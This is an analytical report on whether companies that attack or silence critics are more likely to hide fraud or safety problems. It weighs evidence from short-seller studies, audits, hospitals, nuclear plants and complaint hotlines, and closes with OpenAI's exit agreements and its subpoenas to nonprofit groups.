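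Officials from three companies complained about short sellers at congressional hearings in 1989. The authorities later prosecuted the presidents of two of the companies for fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the third had made false and misleading statements. In April 2008 the head of the investment bank Lehman Brothers said of short sellers, "I will hurt the shorts, and that is my goal." Lehman collapsed five months later. But Lamont chose these examples knowing how they had ended, and only 30 of the 266 companies in his sample left the stock exchange within a year.

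He attributes the companies' poor performance to obstacles to short selling, which allow shares to become too expensive. He does not conclude that guilt was the cause. In his example, two investors both believe a share is worth $200 today because it is equally likely to end up at $300 or $100. Some news is due before then. The first investor thinks the news will show which price the share will reach, while the second thinks it will mean nothing. If the news is good, the first will pay $300 for the share. If it is bad, the second will still pay $200. Each can therefore expect an average price of $250 after the news, and will pay $250 now for a share that both think is worth $200.

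Short sellers normally bet against overpriced shares, which brings the price down. If a company drives them away, its shares can stay overpriced for longer and then do badly, even if it has nothing to hide. Lamont acknowledges that a company's attack on short sellers may also reveal what insiders know, but he says his study does not explore this. He doubts that this alone could explain the results, because investors who understood the signal should have sold at once rather than over three years.

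Lamont's sample also includes only companies that fought, so his figures cannot show how the same companies would have fared if they had kept quiet. Heavily shorted stocks tend to do badly anyway, and short sellers had already bet heavily against these companies before the incidents. On average, the companies ranked above 86% of all listed companies by the share of their stock sold short.

### Companies that hit back and companies that did not

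Brendel and Ryans studied 351 reports that 25 activist short sellers published between 1996 and 2018 about companies listed in the United States. They recorded how each company responded publicly within two weeks, and found a response to only 31% of the reports. They then checked whether the company's shares left the stock exchange (delisting) and whether the SEC took enforcement action over its accounting.

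| Response | Share of reports | Later delisting | Later fraud enforcement | Return in the following year, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 28% | 26% | 3% | −30% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 6% | 50% | 0% | −39% |
| Extra information | 12% | 30% | 2% | −23% |
| Internal investigation | 4% | 50% | 29% | −27% |
| No response | 69% | 24% | 7% | −31% |
| All reports | 100% | 25% | 6% | −30% |

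The first column adds up to more than 100% because a company could respond in several ways.

Each outcome percentage is a share of the companies that gave the response in that row. For example, half of the companies that sued or threatened to sue later left the exchange. Brendel and Ryans sometimes describe the figures the other way round, stating for instance that only 6% of the companies that later faced fraud enforcement had responded. That cannot be right, because each row adds up to about 100% once acquisitions and companies with no severe outcome are included (0%, 50%, 10% and 40% for lawsuits).

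Denials are almost useless for predicting what happens to a company. Delisting followed 26% of denials and 24% of silences, and the two groups had nearly identical returns. The researchers count hostile responses, including insults to the short seller, as denials, so the category mixes bare denials with smears. If smears were a strong warning sign and made up much of the category, denials should have been followed by worse outcomes than silence. Smears may still be a warning sign that is hidden by the bare denials grouped with them.

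The shares of companies that stayed silent did slightly worse over the year than those of companies in Lamont's sample that had fought back, which trailed the market by about 25%. The periods and methods differ, but this suggests that much of the poor performance Lamont found had to do with the kind of company that short sellers choose, whether or not it fights back. Brendel and Ryans also tested whether a company's response was linked to its later returns and found no statistically significant link.

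Whether a company responds partly reflects how badly the report hurt it. In the quarter of cases where the share price fell furthest around publication, 52% of companies responded, compared with 24% in the rest. Companies were also more likely to respond when the short seller had presented new evidence. The companies that responded had therefore generally faced weightier accusations than those that stayed silent.

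### How much a lawsuit reveals

Lawsuits stand out in the table. About 20 of the 351 companies sued or threatened to sue, and 10 of those were later delisted, compared with about 88 of all 351. These figures are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

| | Lawsuit or threat | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later delisting | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| No delisting | 10 | 253 | 263 |
| Total | 20 | 331 | 351 |

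Of the 88 companies that left the exchange, 10 (11.4%) had sued or threatened to sue. Of the 263 others, 10 (3.8%) had done so. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3. By Bayes' rule, knowing that a company sued or threatened to sue raises the estimated odds of delisting from 88:263, or roughly 1:3, to 1:1, and the probability from 25% to 50%.

A rise of that size would be useful to an investor or an inspector, but half of the lawsuits were false alarms by this measure. Someone who investigated only the companies that sued would also have missed 78 of the 88 that were later delisted.

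Law Street Media's *Short Sellers in the Courts* also found that companies seldom sue short sellers, and legal advice may be one reason. Mitts (2023), in *Why Short Attacks May Compel a Company to Sue*, quotes and disagrees with three partners at the law firm Skadden who advise that suing "is not an effective response strategy". A company with a serious problem may follow the partners' advice just as a sound one does, so the lack of a lawsuit is little evidence that a company is sound.

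The ratio of 3 is also uncertain because it depends on only 20 lawsuits or threats. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 7, so the true ratio could be barely above 1.

The higher delisting rate among companies that sued may not come from hostility. When Brendel and Ryans controlled for the companies' finances and other characteristics, lawsuits were associated with a 23-percentage-point higher probability of delisting. The difference fell to 12 points when they also controlled for the year of the report. It fell to 6 points, which they could not distinguish from zero, when they added a control for which short seller wrote the report. A 6-point rise, from 25% to 31%, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

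Which short seller wrote the report could matter, because some provoked far more responses than others. Companies answered 75% of the reports by the research firm Muddy Waters but only 15% of those by Richard Pearson. If a short seller who picks unusually shaky companies also tends to provoke lawsuits, those lawsuits will coincide with delistings even if nothing can be learned about an individual company from its decision to sue.

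A damaging report can also cause both the lawsuit and the delisting. Brendel and Ryans suggest that companies that sue may be trying to recover heavy losses. If a false accusation drives away a sound company's customers and lenders, the company may sue and still fail, and the table would then count the accusation as correct.

None of the 20 companies that sued or threatened to sue later faced fraud enforcement. This is weak evidence that they were innocent, because only about 6% of all the companies in the sample faced enforcement. If the 20 had the same risk as the rest, there would still be a 29% chance that none of them did. The evidence is even weaker if the lawsuits deterred regulators.

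### How often short sellers are right

Delisting is a poor measure of whether a critic was right, since a company can leave an exchange for reasons unrelated to the accusation. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) measures this more directly. It follows 323 public hedge fund campaigns between 1996 and 2019 and finds that later events, such as a regulator's fine, confirmed the allegations in 34% of them. It also cites a study of fraud allegations by a wider range of short sellers, in which later events confirmed about 30%.

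These figures give a base rate for companies that short sellers have publicly accused. At 34%, the odds that an allegation will later prove right are roughly 1 to 2 before anyone looks at the company's response. If a lawsuit had a likelihood ratio of 3 for this outcome too, the odds would become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. With a ratio of 1.3, the probability would be about 40%. Both results are only illustrations, because the ratios come from delistings. The base rate may also be too low, since some true allegations are never confirmed.

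A short seller's report is thus a substantial warning even before the company responds. Molk and Partnoy (2022), in *The Long-Term Effects of Short Selling and Negative Activism*, also found that companies attacked by activists who profit from falling prices later had worse operating performance and faced more lawsuits and regulatory action. In the hedge fund campaigns, Appel and Fos found that how easily people could verify an allegation strongly predicted whether later events confirmed it. An observer with limited time may therefore learn more by checking the accusation than by studying the tone of the company's reply.

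### Why internal investigations preceded the worst outcomes

Companies that announced an internal investigation fared worst, even though this looks like the most cooperative response. Half of the 14 later left the exchange, the same proportion as among companies that sued or threatened to sue. Four of the 14 also faced fraud enforcement, compared with about 6% of the whole sample. An internal investigation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 6 for fraud enforcement, twice the ratio that a lawsuit had for delisting.

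Most of the investigations went badly for the companies. Brendel and Ryans found that three publicly cleared the company and six disclosed wrongdoing. In the other five cases, the company never released the findings and later left the exchange. Unlike the link between lawsuits and delisting, the link between investigations and delisting held after controlling for year and short seller, at 16 percentage points.

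The most likely reason is that directors order an expensive investigation mainly when the accusation is already convincing. More than half of listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to investigate possible wrongdoing only if they see clear signs of fraud or crime. Investors also seem to have found these accusations more convincing. In the three days around publication, shares fell 24% relative to the market at companies that went on to investigate, 14% at companies that issued a denial, and not at all at companies that stayed silent.

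A scale that ranks responses by how they treat critics therefore cannot also measure guilt. An investigation does a critic no harm, but it predicts bad news, partly because it may prove the critic right. The figures are not a reason to avoid investigating, because a company that examines an accusation has a chance of finding the fault. If a regulator counted every announced investigation against the company, companies would have a reason not to investigate.

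### Keeping critics quiet without attacking them

Companies can also avoid awkward questions without any visible conflict. On an earnings call, executives present the latest results and take questions from analysts, who publish recommendations to buy or sell the shares. The company can see who is waiting to speak and chooses whom to call on. *Casting Conference Calls* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2020) tested whether companies that favoured friendly analysts were hiding bad news.

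Cohen, Lou and Malloy compared the recommendations of analysts who spoke on each conference call with those of analysts who followed the company but did not speak. A large gap indicated that the company had favoured its admirers, a practice they call casting. The working-paper version, *Playing Favorites* (2013), covers 91,878 calls by 4,101 companies in the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Japan. By one estimate, between 17% and 22% of companies cast their calls in a given quarter.

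Companies that "cast" their earnings calls, by disproportionately taking questions from bullish analysts, later reported more disappointing earnings and corrected their past accounts more often. An investor who bet against these companies and bought shares in the others would have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. Casting was also more common when executives had a motive to keep the share price up, for instance because they were about to sell their own shares.

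In April 2007 the packaging company Sealed Air took questions only from a few analysts who viewed it especially favourably. They congratulated the chief executive and asked little of substance. Three months later the company missed its earnings forecasts and its shares fell 7%.

Sceptical analysts might have chosen not to ask anything. To test this, Cohen and colleagues looked for calls that ended with a statement that nobody else was waiting to speak. Favourable questioners predicted significantly poor returns only on calls without such a statement, where the company may have left someone waiting. This supports the view that companies were excluding critics, although the researchers had to assume that every analyst who followed a company was listening.

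This result fits the prediction that a company with something to hide may prefer charm to attack. It also suggests checking who is missing from a friendly conversation as a way to detect such behaviour. However, the bad news was often fairly ordinary. In 2013 an analyst who was sceptical about Amazon complained to a newspaper that the company never took his questions, and the next quarter Amazon missed its forecasts, a much less serious problem than a hidden danger.

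### A short seller's own count of lawsuits

Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers And The Future Stock Performance* provides more recent figures on lawsuits, covering 1,100 reports on 906 companies between January 2018 and August 2025. Grizzly is a short seller and was the target of three of the 24 lawsuits it counted, so it benefits if investors regard such lawsuits as a sign of guilt. The Brazilian financial company XP sued Grizzly in July 2025 over a report alleging a "Madoff-like Ponzi scheme", and said the report had cost it more than $100 million, according to Claims Journal's *Brazil’s XP Sues Short Seller Grizzly Research, Alleges Defamation* (2025).

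By its count, all 24 companies that sued had trailed the S&P 500 share index as of August 2025, by an average of 72 percentage points, compared with 29 points for companies that did not sue. Five of the 24 (21%) had gone bankrupt or left the exchange. The rate was much higher in Brendel and Ryans's sample, at 50%, but they also included companies that only made threats, and they followed many of the companies for longer.

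The gap in returns is much larger than the one Brendel and Ryans found between companies that sued and those that stayed silent. Most of the shortfall came after the lawsuit, so an initial fall that provoked the company to sue doesn't fully explain it. But Grizzly Research did not compare companies facing reports of similar severity, and a few very bad results can pull down an average of 24 results.

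Grizzly Research concludes that companies sue mainly as a bluff, but its own figures on outcomes fit this less well. Five of the lawsuits were still pending, and eight of the other 19 had ended in a settlement or a ruling in the company's favour. A bluff might lead to a settlement but would be unlikely to lead to a favourable ruling.

### One hit and one false alarm

At the German payments company Wirecard, fighting critics was clearly an early sign of hidden problems. In early 2019 the Financial Times published evidence of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. In February Germany's financial regulator banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in March the company sued the newspaper. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency. In July John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia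 University, wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Wirecard's most senior executives had directed the fraud.

The lawsuit came 15 months before Wirecard collapsed, so it could have served as an early warning. But the newspaper's evidence was already public and was far more informative than the company's reaction to it. The regulator's ban also shows how a company's critics can come to look like the wrongdoers.

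Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farmland, had a better reason to sue. In July 2018 a short seller questioned the company's solvency in an anonymous online article, and its shares fell 39% in a day. The company sued that month. In June 2021 the short seller retracted the main allegations as part of a settlement, so it would have been wrong to take the lawsuit as a sign of guilt.

Grizzly Research includes Farmland Partners among the companies whose shares trailed the index badly after they sued their critics. A test based on share prices would count the company as evidence that hostility reveals a hidden problem, even though its critic had withdrawn the accusation. Weak returns can have many causes, including the lasting effects of a false report.

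Outsiders can rarely tell at the start of such a dispute whether the company is honest. The D&O Diary's *Affirmative Litigation and Short and Distort Campaigns* (2026) reported that the American company Starfighters Space sued a group of alleged short sellers on 1 May 2026, accusing them of a coordinated campaign to spread false claims and profit from the fall in its share price. An honest or a dishonest company could make that accusation, so whether Starfighters continues the case through disclosure will be more informative.

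### What changed when companies could not sue so easily

Two recent studies examine what happens when companies lose some of their power to sue critics. By 2019, more than 30 American states had passed laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). These laws let a court dismiss a weak case early, and often make the company pay the critic's legal costs. Because states adopted them at different times, researchers can compare companies in states with and without such a law.

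Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that the laws made sudden, severe falls in share prices less likely for companies headquartered in the state. Such crashes can happen when managers hold back bad news until it all comes out at once. The effect was stronger where the local public had more information and bad news could spread widely. Media coverage also became more negative, and companies manipulated their reported earnings less.

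Guernsey, Serfling and Yan (2026), in *When Speaking Freely Pays*, found that the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, fell after states adopted the laws. According to the abstract, more unfavourable information from outsiders became available, and investors faced less uncertainty. Investors apparently preferred hearing more bad news to not knowing what a company might be suppressing.

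More criticism appeared and fewer nasty surprises followed, which is roughly what one would expect from a partial ban on retaliation if hostility had been helping companies hide problems. These results are harder to explain if lawsuits only ever stopped false accusations, because allowing more of those should have left investors worse informed.

However, both studies measure the effect of the laws on companies in general, so they cannot show that the companies that sue are more likely to have a problem. The threat of a lawsuit could suppress useful criticism across a whole state even if companies with and without problems sued equally often. A lawsuit would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would not be evidence for or against a problem.

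### From share prices to safety

All of these studies measure financial outcomes, and an overpriced company is not necessarily dangerous. Brendel and Ryans classified about 36% of the reports they studied as criticising a product, but they did not count injuries, recalls or findings that a product was unsafe. A product can also be dangerous for years before its faults affect the share price, particularly if the people it harms do not know the cause.

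The companies in these samples also differ from some of those where safety matters most. Theranos and FTX had no publicly traded shares, so short sellers could not bet against them. Their critics were mainly employees and journalists, who had less to gain than short sellers from being believed, and employees are easier to frighten with a lawsuit. Hostility could therefore be a stronger or weaker sign of danger at such companies than in the samples.

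To measure it, researchers would need a sample of public accusations that a product was unsafe, including ones that later proved false. They would then compare the number of recalls, injuries and adverse findings by regulators among companies that attacked their critics and those that did not. At the rate Brendel and Ryans observed, it would take about 1,750 accusations to find 100 companies that sued or threatened to sue.

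## How auditors and staff are treated, and what follows

Auditors can ask to see a company's accounts, and nurses and reactor operators watch the work being done, so they are better placed to notice a hidden problem than short sellers, who mostly have to judge from outside. Researchers have studied critics with this kind of access in audits, hospitals, nuclear plants and company complaint systems. Most of this research measures how freely people speak up and does not count hostile acts against them. It therefore tests a related claim, that organisations do worse when the people who know the facts keep quiet or cannot get straight answers.

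### Managers who lie to auditors

American auditors must assess the risk that a client's accounts are fraudulent. *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting* (Bell and Carcello, 2000) compared 77 audits of companies that had committed fraud with 305 audits of companies that had not. It used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of fraud from several warning signs at once and shows which signs add information beyond the others.

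Lying to auditors or being overly evasive with them was a significant sign of fraud in the model. Other significant signs included weak internal controls, rapid growth, inadequate or inconsistent profitability, and undue emphasis on meeting earnings forecasts. Evasiveness was therefore informative even after the model accounted for growth and weak controls, so it was not just a by-product of a chaotic, fast-growing business. The model assessed the fraud cases significantly more accurately than practising auditors did, but there was no significant difference on the honest companies.

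Evasiveness is not always hostile. Dodging a question is closer to silence or bare denial, while refusing to hand over records is withdrawing access. Lying is hard to use as an early sign because managers who falsify accounts nearly always have to lie to the auditor as part of the fraud, and the auditor can record the lie only after learning the truth, which is too late for a warning. The model combined lying with evasiveness, so its results don't isolate how well evasiveness alone would have worked as a warning sign.

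The data also came from people who already knew how each case had ended. Tseng and Chang (2006), in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, trace the 77 frauds to a 1989 study of auditors' past experience and note that the honest cases came from a different period. An auditor who knows that a client committed fraud may remember an ordinary delay as evasion. In earlier work on the same cases, Bell and other colleagues built a model on a random part of the sample and tested it on the rest. This guards against a model that fits only the cases used to build it, but not against hindsight, which would affect both parts equally.

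Fraud made up 20% of the sample because the researchers sought out frauds. A study designed this way can help estimate the likelihood ratio if the memories are accurate, but the base rate must come from another source.

Tseng and Chang repeated the exercise with 45 fraudulent and 206 honest cases from Taiwan's 20 largest accounting firms. Their model classified both kinds of case more accurately than the auditors did. They did not report which warning signs mattered, so their results cannot show whether evasiveness was one of them. Most of the auditors (88%) doubted the model and preferred a checklist or their own experience. But Tseng and Chang cite a 1989 experiment by Pincus in which auditors who had a checklist of red flags did worse than those who had none, probably because the checklist didn't help them weigh one flag against another. Adding "hostile to critics" to such a list could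 make an inspector's judgement worse unless the inspector also knew how much weight to give it.

### Hospitals where staff speak up

In the late 2000s, the public learned of poor care and high death rates at Stafford Hospital in England. Many employees had known about the problems, but some were reluctant to speak up, and people in power ignored others who did. Sir Robert Francis led two inquiries into the hospital, and his 2013 report called for more openness throughout the National Health Service.

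In *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019) examined whether openness was linked to death rates across 137 acute trusts, the NHS organisations that run general hospitals, from 2012 to 2014. They built an openness score from the national staff survey. According to AusDoc's *Fessing up to errors reduces patient deaths*, the questions included whether staff felt encouraged to report errors and able to raise concerns about unsafe practice. The researchers measured mortality with an official indicator that compares a trust's deaths with the number expected for its mix of patients.

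A one-point higher openness score was associated with 6.48% lower mortality. This figure is adjusted for the hospitals' operating capacity, which matters because an overstretched hospital might have both more deaths and staff too busy to report errors.

Todesco, in *When Doctors and Nurses Can Disclose and Discuss Errors*, an article from Toffolutti's university, adds that the average score rose from 13.63 in 2012 to 16.49 in 2014. If every extra point cut deaths by 6.48%, that rise alone would have cut hospital mortality by about 17% in two years, which would be extraordinary. More likely, the 6.48% partly reflects other differences between open and closed hospitals.

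Good management could explain the link between openness and lower mortality, since it could separately make staff more willing to speak up and patients safer. The openness scores were also closely correlated (0.84) with the share of staff who said their trust took action after an error. Acting on reports may be what saves lives, or staff who think well of their employer may simply answer both questions favorably. Low mortality could also make staff more open, because people who work in a hospital with few deaths have less reason to fear reporting. Toffolutti and Stuckler conclude in their abstract that openness "has improved health care quality", but an association over the same three years cannot establish that.

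A stronger test would be to make hospitals more open and see what happens. After the Francis report, the government required trusts to tell patients when something had gone wrong and to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who help staff raise concerns.

In *Openness in the NHS*, McCarthy, Dawson and Martin (2020) looked for a change in national surveys of staff and patients. One measure combined seven questions on how trusts handled errors, including whether they blamed or punished the people involved. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose by 0.02 a year before 2013 and by 0.06 a year afterwards, reaching 3.73 in 2017. Among mental health patients, however, the score for whether staff listened carefully went from rising by 0.3 percentage points a year to falling by 1.9, although the statistical model fitted these answers poorly.

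The Francis report may have caused the faster improvement among staff, but there was no unaffected group of hospitals to compare, and a major reorganisation of the NHS took effect in the same year. McCarthy and colleagues measured opinions, not deaths, so their results cannot confirm that hospitals became safer as staff became happier with how errors were handled.

For *Encouraging openness in health care* (2022), Martin, Chew and colleagues interviewed 70 staff and 18 patients or relatives at six NHS organisations. They found uneven progress towards openness. Memories of harsh treatment of people who had spoken up could deter staff from doing the same years later, so retaliation may go on suppressing warnings after an organisation has stopped it. Even the more open trusts had cliques of senior or well-connected staff whom colleagues were afraid to challenge, and a trust's average survey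 score can hide a dangerous ward where this happens.

The two trusts that had made the most progress had started to reform partly because of serious past problems with safety and openness. A history of silencing staff is therefore not always a sign of present danger.

### Nuclear plants a year later

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks precursors to accidents, such as emergency shutdowns and inspection findings. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared these records with a survey of staff at 63 of the 65 American nuclear sites then in operation. About 100 randomly chosen people at each site received the survey in the summer of 2010, and 48% of them replied. The final version had 60 statements about topics such as managers' commitment to safety, the quality of training and whether people were afraid to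 report their own mistakes.

The table gives the correlation between a site's average survey score and its record in 2010 and 2011. A negative number means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Problem | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
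| All inspection findings linked to safety culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring issues that the site was slow to resolve | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
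| Lost power production | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the eleven correlations were significant in the year of the survey and seven in the following year. The three that were significant in both years were for emergency shutdowns, findings about fixing problems, and chemical impurities. Even a correlation of −0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation between sites unexplained, because the share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation.

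Morrow and colleagues concluded that the links were stronger and more consistent in the same year than a year later. But the overall survey score had about the same average correlation in both years (−0.26 and −0.27). In a further test that split the survey into its nine components, the links to the next year's results mostly disappeared. Only those with concerns taken to the regulator and with chemical impurities remained clearly significant. That test was weak because it used only 63 sites to separate nine overlapping components.

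The 2011 results show that the survey came before some of the problems its scores correlated with, but they don't show that it predicted anything a site's existing record couldn't. A plant with faulty equipment might have had many shutdowns in both 2010 and 2011, and staff who had lived through the 2010 shutdowns would have given their plant low marks. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to check whether adding the survey improved a forecast made from the 2010 record alone.

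Six of the statements measured willingness to raise concerns, the component closest to fear of retaliation. This component was significantly correlated with three of the eleven problems in each year, but only with emergency shutdowns in both. The overall score therefore did better than the component most relevant to the claim about critics. Sites with a stronger "questioning attitude", where staff promptly identified and reported unsafe conditions, tended to have fewer concerns taken to the regulator in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48).

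The rate of ordinary workplace accidents did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. Injury rates were also a poor guide to major hazards at Longford. A company that advertises its low injury rate may be citing a figure unrelated to the danger that worries outsiders.

Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owned the survey. Their data was better than an outsider could have obtained, and it covered nearly every plant rather than a list of famous accidents. They also had some stake in finding that safety culture could be measured, but they called their results exploratory and warned against reading them as cause and effect.

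### Why few complaints can be a bad sign

An inspector can't tell from the number of complaints alone whether staff are speaking up, because that number depends on both how many faults there are and how likely staff are to report them. Suppose one company has 50 faults and staff report 80% of them, while another has 200 faults and staff report 10%. The first company receives 40 complaints and the second 20. Judged by complaints alone, the second company looks twice as good, although it has four times as many faults and its managers have not heard about 180 of them.

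A company can also easily produce a low count of reports. Compliance officers told Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two American accounting professors, that many executive teams had set a goal of zero reports. The professors wrote on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells complaint hotlines, that a company can reach this goal by not telling employees that the reporting system exists or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

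The same thing can happen without any bad intention. At one NHS trust that had made little progress, the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian told Martin and colleagues that at most five or six people got in touch each quarter. The guardian did much of the job by telephone and was largely invisible to staff. At a trust that had made more progress, the guardian went to every induction and asked to attend team meetings. This would probably produce more complaints even if the care was no worse.

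Stubben and Welch tested the two readings of a high complaint count with data from complaint systems at more than 900 public companies. If complaints mainly reflected misconduct, companies with more of them should have faced more lawsuits later. Those companies faced fewer, according to Stubben and Welch's summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The researchers compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six companies do.

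| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

More internal complaints were not associated with more reports to regulators either. Stubben and Welch think complaints give managers a chance to fix problems before those problems end up in court.

The difference in lawsuits is small and may have other causes. Companies that used their systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company would probably attract fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The professors, quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*, said that companies with rapid growth, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings tended to use their systems less. Rapid growth and weak controls were also among Bell and Carcello's warning signs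 of fraud. Complaints may therefore be rarest at the companies where an auditor would most want to hear them. But growth and weak controls could also lead directly to the extra lawsuits, in which case the lack of complaints would be a symptom of those conditions rather than a cause of the lawsuits.

Welch explained in Security Magazine that the data came from NAVEX, which profits if companies believe that hotlines pay for themselves. The figures also exclude companies that had no hotline system or bought one from a competitor. Lawsuits aren't a good measure of danger either. The complaints ranged from theft and harassment to accounting and workplace safety, and a company can have few lawsuits because its victims don't know what harmed them.

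Where people take their complaints may reveal more than how many they make. At the nuclear sites, staff tended to have a weaker questioning attitude where more concerns were taken to the regulator. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go outside when they lose confidence in their employer's process. If so, a rise in outside complaints is a worse sign when internal complaints fall than when they also rise. But outside complaints can also affect the plant, for example by bringing in inspectors who find more faults, so *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), a study for the NRC, tested the relationship in both directions.

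A count of reports also needs a benchmark. In 2025 the median organisation in NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX had recorded. At that rate, a company with 10,000 employees would receive 165 reports a year. If it received five, an inspector should find out whether staff know about the system and what happened to the last few people who used it. It also helps to combine the count with a staff survey, as England's Department of Health did when it ranked trusts on openness (HSJ, *Trusts ranked in 'learning from mistakes' league*).

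### How the evidence compares

| | What researchers measured | Outcome | Did the measure come first? | Is the outcome about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Lying or evasiveness towards auditors | Accounting fraud | Unclear, because auditors described the cases afterwards | No |
| Hospitals | Staff survey on openness | Deaths | No, both cover the same three years | Yes |
| Nuclear plants | Staff survey on safety culture | Shutdowns, inspection findings and errors | Yes, for the 2011 records | Yes, but mostly precursors to accidents |
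| Complaint systems | How much staff used them | Lawsuits and settlements | Yes, by one to three years | Only in part |

The audit study is the closest of the four to the claim about critics, because it concerns how managers treated someone who was checking on them. But it is the most exposed to hindsight and is not about safety. The hospital study has the most important outcome, but its timing is poor. I would give the nuclear study the most weight, because staff answered the survey before the 2011 problems occurred and nearly every plant in the country took part.

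Even there, the signal is modest. The correlation for extra oversight in 2011 was −0.3. If we assume for simplicity that both measures follow a bell curve, about 38% of the sites in the worst quarter on the survey would be in the worst quarter for performance a year later, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which is between the ratios for lawsuits against short sellers (3 before any controls and 1.3 after), although the outcomes are too different for a close comparison.

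None of the safety studies counted dismissals, threats or gag clauses. A plant where managers punish critics could get the same survey score as one where managers ignore them, but only the first would be hostile as defined here. The results are therefore stronger evidence for listening to staff than for treating retaliation as a sign of danger. They also show that a survey is more useful when it allows comparison between sites. The 63 nuclear sites answered the same questions in the same summer, so a low score stood out, whereas Boeing's survey on undue pressure covered only one manufacturer.

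## How AI developers have responded to critics

Comparisons of AI developers have to rely on scattered episodes because there is no common survey like the one at the nuclear sites. Most became public because an employee left or a reporter obtained a document. Each episode raises the same three questions as the earlier cases, about timing, safety and what a sound company would have done.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

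In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The blog post *OpenAI exodus* puts the equity he gave up at 85% of his family's net worth.

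Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees they could keep their equity and released most of them from the promise. It also set up an anonymous hotline for staff, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A group of senators still wanted to know more about its employment practices, and Senator Schatz's office (2024) gave the company until 13 August to answer.

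Many well-run companies ask people to sign non-disparagement clauses when they leave, usually in return for severance pay. Threatening to take away something the employee has already earned is much less common, so it is stronger evidence that a company fears criticism. But outsiders could not have used this threat as a warning, because the secrecy clause hid it until Vox obtained the documents.

It is also unclear what the agreements hid, but the best candidate is a security breach. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company had told its staff and board but not the public. The agreements would have discouraged former employees from mentioning the breach, but nobody has shown that they kept any particular person quiet about it.

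Kokotajlo was free to talk because he had not signed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on long-term AI safety had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AI's risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial. In December 2025, WIRED reported that another researcher, who had left in September, had accused the company of silencing research, this time on AI's economic effects. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded that research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. No outsider has seen the unpublished work in either dispute, which would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI held back papers because they were weak or because they were unwelcome.

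### The subpoenas to nonprofit groups

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its plan to become a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to subpoena documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised the plan, at least seven of them by NBC News's count.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that works on AI policy. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home that August. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said the company had asked for his communications with journalists and congressional offices.

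Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company was entitled to ask who was paying for it. He called such subpoenas normal in litigation. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode.

A sound company with a very rich opponent might well want to know whether he was funding its other critics. That would justify asking about money, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages about a state bill. Even if a group with only a few employees can successfully resist a subpoena, it loses time and has to pay lawyers, so this was a hostile act on the scale used here, whatever OpenAI's motive.

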